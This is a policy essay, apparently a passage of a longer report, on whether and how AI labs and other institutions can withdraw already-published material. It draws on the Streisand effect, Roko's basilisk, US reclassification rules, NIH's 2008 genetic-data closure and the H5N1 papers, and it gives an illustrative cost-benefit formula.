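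They therefore also looked at censorship that had held for a long time. The US government denied rumours of its plots against Fidel Castro for about 15 years, until a Senate investigation in 1975 confirmed a scheme involving the mafia. A 1996 book described Echelon, an international electronic spying system, but reached few people beyond those already worried about surveillance. In both cases, a small group knew a great deal, a larger group knew a little, and most people knew nothing. Both were only partial successes, since a perfectly kept secret couldn't appear in the article.

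Jansen and Martin think the outcome depends on a contest over public outrage. Censors hide what they did, discredit the person they are silencing, offer a more innocent explanation, go through official procedures, or use threats and rewards. Their opponents expose the removal and try to get it into the news. The theory fits the cases well, but Jansen and Martin chose the cases and interpreted them afterwards, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a backfire is.

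Bradshaw noticed that most articles on the Streisand effect repeat the same ten or so examples. He guessed that backfires large enough to reach the general news are rare, since Google receives a vast number of takedown requests and almost none attract attention. Someone he consulted told him that "most people respond to cease and desist letters by ceasing and desisting". He also cited Xue and colleagues (2016), who found that traffic to links Google had removed from its search results did not rise on average when someone republished them, although it did in some cases. Nabi (2014), by contrast, found large jumps in searches for blocked content in Turkey and Pakistan, but these soon faded, and he had chosen prominent cases.

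Withdrawn AI papers probably follow the same pattern. Few of the more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers that Rao and colleagues collected can have attracted much attention. But most of their authors were correcting mistakes or tidying up, so the collection is weak evidence of how people would react to a paper that its authors called dangerous.

A low rate of national scandals should also only partly reassure an AI lab. Bradshaw describes a diving company, Maldives Scuba Diving, that sued the owners of a forum over users' claims that its equipment was unsafe. The national press ignored the case, but divers, who were the company's customers, did not. Similarly, if the few thousand people who can use a new training method all hear about its withdrawal on a technical forum, it doesn't matter that nobody else does. Such local backfires are probably much more common than famous ones, and much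 harder for researchers to count.

### Roko's basilisk

The AI alignment community has a well-known example of this effect. In July 2010 a user named Roko published a post on LessWrong, a forum Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not done enough to help create it. The threat could influence only people who had thought about it, so if the argument were right, reading it would put the reader in danger. People later called the argument Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

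Few people find the argument convincing. Once the AI exists, punishing anyone for the past would use resources without making its creation happen any sooner. Roko relied on unorthodox theories of rational choice, under which an agent might carry out a threat because people in the past could have predicted that it would. Even under these theories, the AI has no reason to threaten people who refuse to respond to threats.

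Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments and deleted the post. He then banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. Some members objected more to the censorship than they had cared about the post. One threatened to slightly increase the risk of human extinction every time a moderator deleted a comment.

The post survived because readers had saved it and other websites republished it. The ban also moved the discussion to places where LessWrong's critics could describe the argument as they liked, while members could not explain on the forum why they rejected it. In 2014 *Slate* ran an article about it headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In 2018 gossip columns reported that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had met through a joke about it.

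Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko before deleting Roko's post. He said he had never thought the argument was correct, but it seemed close to other ideas that might hurt people who learned of them, and he saw no benefit in spreading it. He had also been shocked that Roko would immediately publish an idea he believed could get its readers tortured. He regretted his outburst but still defended the principle that people shouldn't spread potential hazards.

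Yudkowsky's explanation shows that the public can misunderstand why something was removed. Many outsiders took the deletion as proof that he believed in the basilisk, and the story that a group of AI researchers had scared themselves into silence became more popular than the argument. A lab that withdrew a paper as a precaution could likewise convince people that a doubtful method works.

No one can know how famous the post would have become if Yudkowsky had ignored it. LessWrong has published many strange ideas that hardly anyone remembers, which suggests that the ban made a large difference. But an idea that supposedly harms anyone who reads it makes an unusually good story, and journalists might have found it anyway. A withdrawn paper about training neural networks would make a much less interesting story.

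### When a removal is likely to backfire

No study has compared a large sample of removals to find out which features make them backfire. The available cases and measurements suggest several, some better supported than others.

A removal gets more attention if the *owner is well known*. A newspaper has little reason to report that an unknown student has deleted a repository, but many people follow what a leading AI lab does. The owner's fame matters separately from the item's. Streisand was famous, but few people knew about the photograph, so many could still become curious about it.

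If a project has an *existing audience*, somebody will probably notice the removal and have a copy. The people who stayed on Instagram after the block had received more likes and comments before it than those who left, so they had more to lose. Hobbs and Roberts expected people to evade a block most often when they couldn't easily find a substitute. WizardLM-2 fits this expectation, since its admirers uploaded it again within hours. However, many of them would probably have copied any promising new model.

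*Abrupt removal* interrupts what people are doing. Hobbs and Roberts contrast the Instagram block with China's treatment of Google, which the government slowed for years before blocking it completely in 2014. They suggest that this may have weaned people off Google without giving them a sudden reason to get a VPN. They did not measure the effect of the slower method, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Gradual removal is also of limited use to a lab with a dangerous file online, since every day of delay allows more downloads.

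*Legal threats* give a story a conflict, a victim and often a public record. Bridgeport Hospital in Connecticut sued a widower for talking to a newspaper about his wife's fatal infection, in apparent breach of a confidentiality agreement. It dropped the case after national coverage made it look heartless. In 2013 a French intelligence agency threatened to arrest a volunteer Wikipedia administrator unless he deleted an article about a military radio station. The article was soon back online and briefly became the most viewed page on French Wikipedia, even though most of its information came from a documentary made with the air force's help. Streisand wrote in 2023 that she had thought her lawyer was only asking the photographer to remove her name from the picture. A polite request might also have failed, but it would have given journalists less to write about.

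Finally, *easy copying* lets people act on their irritation with almost no effort. In 2007 a group of companies demanded that several websites delete a 16-byte number that could help people decrypt films on HD DVDs. Within a month the number was on more than 280,000 web pages, on T-shirts and in a song, and most of the people spreading it had surely never wanted to decrypt a film. A training trick that fits in one sentence could spread the same way. A dataset of several hundred million images would be harder to spread, because a protester would need somewhere to host it.

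## How governments and biologists have closed public information again

Under the US government's written test for taking back released information, an agency may not make a document secret again if recovering it would draw too much attention to it (the Streisand effect). Biologists had no such rule in 2008 or 2011, when they had to decide quickly whether to restrict information that others had already seen.

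### The American rule for reclassifying documents

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying information, which means making it secret for reasons of national security. Section 1.7(c) covers information that an agency has declassified and properly released. The agency may reclassify it only on these conditions:

- The head of the agency approves in writing, after the agency has determined for each document that reclassification is necessary to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage to the national security".
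- The agency can reasonably recover the information "without bringing undue attention to the information".
- The agency promptly tells the President's National Security Advisor and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification.
- If the public has been able to use the document at the National Archives, the agency head also notifies the Archivist, who runs them. The Archivist closes access while ISOO's director decides whether to approve, and the agency head can appeal to the President.

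The last condition addresses the problem of delay that Conjecture's readers raised. Access stops before the argument begins, so nobody can make new copies while officials decide.

The second condition is the hardest for published AI research to meet. A repository with hundreds of public forks would fail it, but a report that a few people have read on the lab's own website might pass. "Reasonably" and "undue" leave a lot to judgement, but an official must still consider whether the recovery will work before ordering it.

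The order also bars officials from classifying anything to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified, whereas Conjecture defaulted to secrecy when in doubt about a new project. Classification must also eventually end, usually within 25 years.

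These rules apply only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, so an agency can't use them on a paper that a private AI lab wrote and published independently. They were still in force in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The appeals panel it describes had more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. Someone who appeals to have a secret document declassified may therefore wait a long time.

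Section 1.7(c) doesn't cover leaks, because a leaked document is still classified. *When Does Public Disclosure Make Secrecy Moot?* (Aftergood, 2011) describes a request by the American Civil Liberties Union for 23 diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. The State Department released 11 with parts blacked out and withheld the other 12, although anyone could read all 23 online. American courts have generally accepted this practice, partly because an adversary can learn something from official confirmation that it can't learn from a leak. (A lab whose training method has leaked has the same reason not to confirm that the method works.) In 1975 one court said that information might be so widely known that confirming it would add nothing, but it gave no criteria for recognising such a case.

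### The records that disappeared from the National Archives

In 2005 the historian Matthew Aid noticed that documents he had used at the US National Archives were no longer on the open shelves. He had copies of some, so he could see what officials had removed. Many contained nothing sensitive and some dated from the Second World War, according to the Center for Effective Government's *National Archives Reclassification Revealed* (2006). The archives had also replaced withdrawn records with notices, which showed researchers where records were missing.

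Aid wrote to the archives in December 2005 and sent 15 examples the next month. The resulting *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (ISOO, 2006) found ten efforts to remove records, the first of which began in 1999. Together they had taken at least 25,315 records out of public use. The archives had signed classified agreements with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force on how to carry out the removals.

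The original 1995 order already banned reclassifying properly released information. A 2003 amendment allowed it under conditions similar to the present ones, but without the words about undue attention. No agency had reported using the new provision by the time the audit began. The agencies mostly argued that they weren't reclassifying anything, because other officials had released the records without authority. They said the records had therefore been classified all along and the conditions didn't apply. This was sometimes true, but ISOO found at least 162 likely reclassifications that broke the order.

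ISOO then checked a sample of 1,353 withdrawn records from five of the efforts. It counted a withdrawal as appropriate if at least some of the record clearly met the standard for secrecy:

| Who withdrew the records | Records withdrawn | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
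| Kennedy Presidential Library | 816 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after finding documents online | 254 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the sample, 24% of the withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and another 12% were questionable. People usually quote these figures, but they overstate the share of mistakes among all the withdrawn records. The sample included all 134 of the emergency agency's records, which all failed because the agency had broken procedural rules, but only 403 of the Air Force's 17,702. If each effort is weighted by its size, about 12% of the withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and 17% were questionable. Even if every questionable withdrawal was a mistake, that is roughly 6,400 records out of 22,000, whereas the Center for Effective Government reported more than 8,500 out of 25,000.

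Agencies made more mistakes when they were protecting another agency's secrets. At the Kennedy Library, staff flagged 405 documents that might be sensitive and asked the agencies concerned to review them. The agencies found that 319 could be released in full and only 18 had to stay entirely secret. People who remove material as a precaution will probably remove too much if they lack the knowledge to judge it.

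ISOO also criticised withdrawals of records that did contain secrets. Agencies had usually asked whether they were allowed to keep a record secret, but seldom whether removing it would do any good. Some of the information was already in the State Department's published histories or the CIA's own public database. A memo from the 1950s might have had no obvious connection to current security until an agency singled it out. Archives staff had warned about this at the time, but the agencies ignored them.

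During its search of the State Department files, the CIA withdrew a large number of unclassified records to conceal which ones it cared about. This weakens the signal from each removal, as in the Bayes calculation for AI repositories. But members of the public who requested the harmless records waited for up to four years, and ISOO had to investigate whether officials had wrongly refused some requests on security grounds. An AI lab could likewise hide the removal of one dangerous repository by withdrawing several harmless ones with it, but people who used the harmless ones would lose access to them.

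In 2005 the CIA discovered that a researcher had put declassified documents online. It searched about 50,000 pages in the part of the archives that the documents came from and withdrew 254 records. Anyone who compared the researcher's website with what remained in the archives could work out which documents worried the CIA. Many of the withdrawals that the Information Security Oversight Office considered appropriate were made because a distribution list included a CIA official's name. Nearly all of these involved one of two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of those names.

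After the audit, the agencies agreed to tell the public whenever they withdrew records, and how many. The first count, the National Archives' *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals*, starts with April to June 2006. The Archivist also ruled out any more classified agreements. Three years later, the Obama administration added the condition about undue attention.

### The genetic data that NIH closed for ten years

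In August 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) closed public access to some of its genetic data. The data came from studies that compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at many thousands of positions where humans commonly differ. NIH had let anyone download pooled results, which gave the frequency of each genetic variant in each group. Researchers had assumed that pooling so many people's results would hide every individual.

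Nils Homer, David Craig and colleagues showed that it didn't. Their method starts with a person's DNA profile, which the investigator must have from somewhere else. At position *j*, let *Y* be the frequency of a variant in that person (0, ½ or 1, since people have two copies), *M* its frequency in the study group, and *P* its frequency in a similar population. The investigator calculates

$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

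This is positive when the person is closer to the study group than to the wider population. For somebody who wasn't in the study, the values average out at about zero. A participant's own DNA pulls the group's frequencies very slightly towards it, so the average is a little higher. The pull at a single position is far too small to notice, but it accumulates over thousands. With *s* independent positions and *N* people in the group, the signal relative to random noise is very roughly

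$$\sqrt{s/N}$$

For a group of 1,000, that is about 3 with 10,000 positions and about 22 with 500,000. A value of 3 would be suggestive, and 22 would be close to proof. Real positions aren't fully independent, so the true values are lower. A new way of analysing the published data had made it less anonymous, although the data itself hadn't changed.

NIH removed the pooled files, which contained no names, from its public databases on 25 August, a few days before the study appeared in a journal. Researchers could still get them by applying and agreeing to protect participants' confidentiality. NIH (2008) knew of nobody who had used the method on its data. It also pointed out that a match would reveal only that the person belonged to a certain group, such as the patients in a study of some disease.

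The *Los Angeles Times* reported that NIH had "quietly blocked" two public DNA databases, as quoted in Open Access News' *NIH takes two OA DNA databases offline to protect patient privacy* (2008). The databases covered more than 60,000 patients, and scientists had begun posting the information eight months earlier. NIH kept the closure quiet only while carrying it out, and published its own explanation three days after the removal.

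NIH could do this because it managed the databases that most people used, and it could close them within a day without asking anyone. It already vetted applicants for access to individual participants' data, which had never been public, so it only had to move the pooled files into the same restricted system. Two other large hosts, the Wellcome Trust's consortium in Britain and the Broad Institute in Boston, took down similar data. NIH could also put results from later studies straight into the restricted system, so the closure protected people whose data had never been public.

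The closure did not affect copies that researchers had already downloaded. Pooled results had also appeared in journal articles, talks and other databases, and NIH could only urge scientists to be careful with them. But identifying someone from a copy required that person's detailed DNA profile, which few people outside research could obtain in 2008. Approved researchers also had little reason to share old copies in protest, since they could get the official version by filling in a form. By contrast, anyone who gets a copy of a dangerous AI model can use it immediately.

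American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* reported concerns that the restriction might do more harm than the very small risk of identifying a donor, because having to apply for access would delay some studies or prevent them altogether. NIH later made the process easier by combining many studies' pooled results into one collection, as its *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data* describes. One successful application gave a researcher access to the whole collection for a year, including anything NIH added during that time. Applicants had to explain what they wanted to do with the data, and NIH published their explanations.

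On 1 November 2018, NIH (2018) announced that it would again let anyone see the pooled results of most studies. It had consulted the public twice and concluded that open access had large benefits and little risk to privacy. NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) makes an exception for studies that might raise additional privacy concerns, such as those of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. According to the *Directors Report* (2019) of NHGRI, NIH's genome research institute, the institution that submits a study can mark its results as sensitive, which keeps them restricted. Open access to the rest was due to begin in May 2019.

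Homer's method still worked in 2018, but NIH had reassessed how much the risk mattered. It could well have applied the narrower rule years earlier. But in August 2008 it had no time to sort thousands of results into sensitive and ordinary ones, so closing everything first was reasonable.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference in Malta that September. Other specialists therefore knew the general result, but most of the methods were still in unpublished manuscripts.

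The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, whether the journals should publish. From 12 October, couriers delivered the manuscripts to eight members, who were ordered to protect them and destroy them afterwards. The review soon involved all 22 voting members and about two dozen others, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. By Conjecture's formula, 46 people who are each 99% reliable have a 63% chance of all keeping a secret, and that count excludes the authors, their colleagues and the journals.

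The board recommended publishing the conclusions but leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work, advice it had never given before. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported that the government passed this advice on to *Science* and *Nature* in December. The board was worried about bioterrorism, but Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that it also feared the details would lead more well-meaning scientists to work on the viruses in more laboratories, making an accidental release more likely. AI capabilities research raises a similar concern, because the people most likely to use a dangerous result are often competent researchers with ordinary motives.

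The editors would consider publishing shortened papers only if health officials and flu researchers who needed the details could still get them. The government promised to create a way of sharing them but still hadn't found one when the board met again at the end of March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) mentions complex questions, many of them legal. A panel convened by the World Health Organization had also not supported the proposal, according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*.

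In 2008, NIH already had a database, a committee to judge applications and a familiar group of users. In 2012, the government had to decide who around the world had a legitimate need to know, and then find a secure and lawful way to reach them. It had recommended redaction before knowing whether it could do either.

At the March meeting, the board considered revised manuscripts, new evidence about the virus and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some changes. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable anyone to do harm soon and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States appeared to withhold useful health information.

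The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted that existing surveillance could use the findings in the near future. One of them, Michael Osterholm, directed CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* quotes his complaint that the decision "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". He argued that Fouchier already had another result that would raise the same questions.

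Both papers had appeared by the end of June 2012. Redaction was much harder to defend because there was no system for sharing the omitted details, so leaving out the methods would have kept them from health officials as well as from terrorists. The lack of such a system wasn't the majority's main argument for publication.

The board did not set out specific criteria for restricting H5N1 research until November, in NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). It named four features that could justify changing what researchers publish, when they publish it or who receives it:

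1. The research creates a virus that could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
4. Someone could misuse the results with little extra information and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

A study doesn't need to meet all four, and one can be decisive if it is serious enough. The third allows a temporary restriction, since researchers could publish once a countermeasure was widely available. The board admitted that applying the list would depend on "informed but subjective judgments", as its own 12–6 vote had shown.

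Researchers had more success in restricting work they hadn't done yet. In January 2012, 36 leading flu scientists agreed to stop this type of experiment for 60 days, and they later extended the pause beyond the papers' publication. The board also wanted institutions to look for such risks early in a project. By the time a manuscript is ready for a journal, many people already know the results.

### How the four cases compare

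| | People who had the information | Control over hosting | Test | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Few enough for the agency to recover it quietly | Usually the government's own archives | Written conditions, with outside approval for archived documents | Secrecy normally expires, and people can appeal |
| National Archives | Unknown, including historians with copies | Complete for the originals, none for copies | Written conditions, which agencies mostly avoided | Partial, after the audit |
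| NIH data | Unknown, after eight months of free downloads | NIH's own databases, with other large hosts also closing theirs | A demonstrated method for detecting participants | Mostly, after ten years |
| H5N1 papers | Dozens for the full details, many more for the general result | The authors and two journals | A general weighing of risks and benefits, with specific criteria only afterwards | Yes, after about three months |

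The H5N1 details had reached far fewer people than the other material, yet the effort to keep them closed failed first. A secret can be kept when few people hold it, but the authors and editors wanted to publish, and the government had promised access to an international group of users without having a way to provide it. NIH couldn't count the people who had its data, but its closure lasted because it controlled the main source and gave legitimate users another way to get the data.

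A clear test also wasn't enough, because the agencies at the National Archives had the most explicit rule and evaded it by calling what they were doing something else. Nobody stopped them until a historian complained. An AI lab could similarly avoid its own conditions by calling the withdrawal of a dangerous model routine maintenance.

The reversals are hard to interpret because they happened for different reasons. The board changed its advice on H5N1 partly because the manuscripts and the evidence had changed, so its first decision may have been reasonable at the time. NIH decided it had restricted more than it needed to, and could correct this easily because the files were intact and researchers had been using them all along. Some of the damage at the National Archives was permanent. The CIA had searched the State Department boxes so many times that many documents were out of their original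 order, and returning the withdrawn records couldn't restore that order.

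## When tightening is justified

Under the American rule for reclassifying documents, officials must consider both how much damage the information could do and whether they can recover it without drawing attention to it. An AI lab that regrets a release has to weigh the same two things, but there are usually more copies in circulation and more legitimate users who would be disappointed. The lab also needs to consider whether more dangerous people would find the material if it removed the release or if it did nothing.

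### Counting dangerous readers

A short formula with invented numbers illustrates the comparison. It is not an established model.

Suppose the lab does nothing. Let *R* be the number of further people who would find the material and could do harm with it, before somebody else reached the same result and made it available. *R* leaves out people who already have a copy, because removal can't affect them. Let *s* be the share of these readers whom removal would stop. (In the earlier comparison of audiences, *s* was the share who found the item, so the meaning here is the reverse.) Let *m* be the factor by which publicity about the removal multiplies interest. If the lab removes the material, the number of dangerous readers who still get it is

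$$R \times m \times (1 - s)$$

This is smaller than *R* only if *m*(1 − *s*) is below 1.

For example, if 50 such people would find the material each month and others would catch up in four months, which is about how far open models have recently trailed closed ones, *R* is 200. If news of the removal doubles interest, *m* is 2 and 400 people look for the material. If removal stops 80% of them, 80 still get it, which is 120 fewer than if the lab had done nothing. If it stops only 30%, 280 get it, which is 80 more than if the lab had done nothing.

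The break-even value of *s* is 1 − 1/*m*, so a removal that doubles interest has to stop at least half of the people looking, and one that increases interest tenfold has to stop at least 90%. A removal that nobody notices helps if it stops anyone.

### Which readers belong in the count

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. These people are skilled enough to use the result but not to have discovered it themselves.

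Each part of a project helps different people. A new insight mostly helps strong teams that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since a strong team can write its own from the paper, and model weights help those who can't afford the training. Deleting the code while the paper stays up therefore does almost nothing to hinder a well-funded competitor, but it could be the most useful step a lab takes if it is worried about amateurs.

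Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, make a similar point about biology, where a hostile government might be able to use information that a terrorist group could do no harm with. They also observe that many dangerous projects need several pieces of information, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to release. That piece may be practical know-how rather than the main result. In an AI paper, it could well be an appendix of training settings.

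The formula counts all dangerous readers equally, which can badly mislead a lab. Suppose 190 of the 200 are casual misusers who would each do one unit of harm, and 10 are skilled people who would each do 100. Removal stops 90% of the casual readers but only 10% of the skilled ones, and publicity doubles interest in both groups, so 38 casual readers and 18 skilled ones get the material. The number of readers falls from 200 to 56, but the harm rises from 1,190 units to 1,838. If nobody had noticed the removal, the number of readers would have fallen by 86%, but the harm would have fallen by only about 23%, to 919 units.

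### Adding harm, lost benefits and costs

Let *h* be the average harm expected from each dangerous reader, *B* the benefits that legitimate users lose, and *C* the cost of carrying out the removal. Removal is then worthwhile if

$$h \times R \times [1 - m(1 - s)] > B + C$$

In the successful example above, removal prevents 120 dangerous people from getting the material. If 5,000 legitimate users each lose $100 worth of work, and lawyers and staff time cost $50,000, the removal is worthwhile only if each dangerous reader would do more than about $4,600 of damage on average.

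Research that might contribute to a catastrophe easily passes this threshold, at least in theory. If a reader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected damage from that reader is $10,000. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected damage is only $10, and nobody knows how to tell these two probabilities apart. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether to withdraw a paper.

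A lab also can't justify a removal that is going to backfire by saying the material was so dangerous that it had to try something. If *m*(1 − *s*) is above 1, removal adds dangerous readers, and the more harm each of them can do, the worse the decision is.

### What an owner can estimate

Some of these inputs are much easier to estimate than others:

| Input | What the owner can go on | How good the estimate will be |
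|---|---|---|
| *R*, further dangerous readers | Download and citation rates, and how close other groups seem to be | Poor, since logs don't show who is dangerous |
| *s*, share stopped | Known forks, copies and derivatives, and whether hosts will cooperate | Fair for weights and datasets, poor for ideas |
| *m*, effect of publicity | Past cases, which range from no measurable effect to an increase of many thousands of times | Very poor before the removal |
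| *h*, harm per reader | Tests of what people can do with the material, and expert opinion | Poor, and worst for rare disasters |
| *B*, benefits lost | Downloads, citations, and what users say they need | Fair for present uses |
| *C*, cost of removal | Staff time, legal fees, and damage to the lab's reputation for openness | Fair |

Researchers can sometimes measure the product *m*(1 − *s*) without measuring *m* and *s* separately. The product was about 1.12 for loans of the most frequently banned library books and about 0.53 for posting on Instagram after China blocked it. Neither figure is specific to dangerous readers or comes from AI research.

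Since *m* is hard to guess, it may be better to work backwards from the break-even point. If a lab expects removal to stop 80% of people, removal would backfire only if it increased interest more than fivefold. That seems unlikely for an obscure repository that disappears without an announcement, but it is quite possible for a model from a famous lab whose admirers are waiting for the next release.

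The benefits lost also depend on how the material is removed. People who already have a copy lose little when the original is taken down, whatever they want it for. But a public request to delete copies could take the material away from many legitimate users and very few dangerous ones, because universities and companies will mostly comply and people who intend to misuse it mostly won't.

Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has larger consequences than overestimating it. This is good advice for a lab that hasn't published yet, but it is less helpful afterwards. If the lab also doesn't know how much attention removing the material would attract, removal isn't clearly the cautious choice.

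### Five conditions for a withdrawal

A withdrawal on grounds of danger is easiest to justify if it meets these conditions:

- *Severe harm.* Each dangerous reader has to matter enough to outweigh what legitimate users lose. Embarrassment, or a small advantage to spammers, won't usually be enough.
- *Few copies.* The owner should be able to reach most of them, or at least the ones that newcomers would find.
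- *Detail that is hard to rebuild.* Removing a file does little if a competent reader could recreate it from the abstract in a weekend.
- *A delay worth having.* Other people will probably reach the result eventually, so something useful has to happen in the meantime.
- *A way to act without much notice.* The owner needs to keep *m* low.

Someone could use the delay to patch software, finish a vaccine or build a detection tool. For a lab that worries about powerful AI arriving too soon, as Conjecture did, the delay itself is the benefit. Even an extra week has some value to such a lab, but withholding a single training technique might delay powerful AI by very little.

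The third condition resembles a test in a reading guide by Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects aimed at the long-term future. The guide summarises advice to consider first how powerful a piece of information is, meaning how large an effect it could have, and then how rare it is, meaning how many others know it or soon will. If it is powerful but not rare, the advice is to control what people do with it, as governments do by banning the building of nuclear weapons. Controlling the information itself makes sense only if it is both powerful and rare.

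However, information can be public without being well known. The same guide gives the example of people poisoning capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, which had long been possible but began happening all at once after publicity. A dangerous method in an unread paper might therefore satisfy the conditions even after years online. But if hardly anyone is finding the paper, *R* is also small, and drawing attention to the paper would be a serious mistake. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing.

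Some cases are fairly clear. If a lab posted a repository last night with tuned settings for a dangerous system, and eleven people have downloaded it, the lab should probably take it down at once. If a training trick fits in one sentence and 300 papers already cite it, the lab should leave it public, even if it regrets publishing it. An image generator with a few thousand downloads is a harder case. Removing it from the main websites would stop many casual misusers, but somebody would almost certainly repost it.

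A lab can leave its old paper online and still keep unpublished follow-up work secret. No outsider has that work yet, so *s* is close to 1. Few people notice when a paper fails to appear, so *m* is also close to 1.

### Should a lab count on being overtaken?

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the calculation and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, every lab could publish because the others are about to, even if they would all have preferred to wait.

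The same reasoning applies to withdrawal. A lab that leaves dangerous material online because a competitor has nearly caught up gives the competitor an excuse to publish too. Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 for a similar reason.

This principle works best if only a few labs could produce the result and each would notice the others' restraint. If hundreds of groups could produce it, one of them will almost certainly publish, and the lab's users will have lost access for nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe disregard only publication by other researchers. They still take into account attackers who would discover the result for themselves, so even on their view *R* shouldn't include people who don't need the lab's paper.

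### Should withdrawn work go straight to secret?

Conjecture advised against moving public work to private because anything dangerous enough to redact should be secret. Limiting the work to a short list of people also makes a leak less likely. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 77% for a list of five people and 21% for a group of 30. If the group is vaguely defined, nobody can tell all its members that the rules have changed, because nobody knows exactly who they are.

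Conjecture's secret lists could include outsiders, so a lab could add a few specialists building defences against a dangerous technique. The rule becomes a problem only when the lab doesn't know which outsiders it needs, or needs too many of them.

In 2013, researchers reported a new kind of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, which they said existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence for safety, and the journal agreed because there was no known antitoxin. As Lewis and colleagues point out, withholding the sequence also meant that few groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Secrecy had delayed the correction of a mistake about how dangerous the toxin was. Sharing the sequence with a short list of laboratories might have fixed this if the list had included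 the right one, but the people who choose such a list are the same people who made the mistake, and they can't easily tell who would notice it.

A project can also have too many legitimate users for a list of a dozen names. NIH gave its restricted genetic data to any researcher who had a suitable purpose and agreed to protect participants. The developers of Grover, the text generator whose code the Brown students adapted, let researchers request the larger model's weights by email for several months before releasing the weights to everyone. Both are examples of managed access, in which the owner checks each applicant and sets conditions. Such a group can be large, but the owner can name everyone in it, unlike Conjecture's "fuzzy group".

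Giving more people access also adds less risk when the material was once public, because it may no longer be secret. Suppose ten people at a lab have access, each with a 1% chance of leaking the work, and the lab is considering adding 20 more to build defences. If the work was never public, adding them raises the chance of a leak from about 10% to 26%, so they are worth including only if their defences would reduce the damage from a leak by at least 63%.

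If instead the work used to be public, and there is a 50% chance that a dangerous person already has a copy, adding the 20 people raises the overall chance that somebody dangerous gets it from about 55% to 63%. They are then worth including if they would reduce the damage by just 13%. These figures are invented too, but in general a lab protects less by excluding defenders, and needs them more, when copies are more likely to have escaped.

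Conjecture's rule therefore suits the research it was written for. Nobody outside the lab needs the details of a faster training method to defend against it. The rule would work poorly for methods of attacking software or faking voices, because many people have to prepare for what those methods can do.

### Arguments for more closure

People who want more secrecy in AI safety research mostly want it before publication, when it is easier. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a well-known case for it in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, because people who understand a model have a better chance of controlling it. But they may also see how to make it more capable, and he encourages researchers who reach that point to keep their work closed.

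In 2023, Soares thought that interpretability research was not yet close to such insights, and that making it private would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to help control powerful AI, it would first produce serious improvements in capability, so researchers would need to start working privately before it succeeded. He also said that keeping direct capabilities research private was much more important.

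He didn't want researchers to work alone, so he proposed a network across several organisations whose members would share their results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. In Conjecture's terms, this is private rather than secret, so two groups with very similar fears disagreed about how many people they could trust.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, recommend deciding case by case. They would first show work with a high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. They found that interpretability had led to very few improvements in capability so far, but warned against taking much comfort from this, because the field may not have been good enough yet to help anyone. They also expect a few publications to have most of the impact, so a lab that has released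 five minor results without harm hasn't learned much about the risk of releasing a major one.

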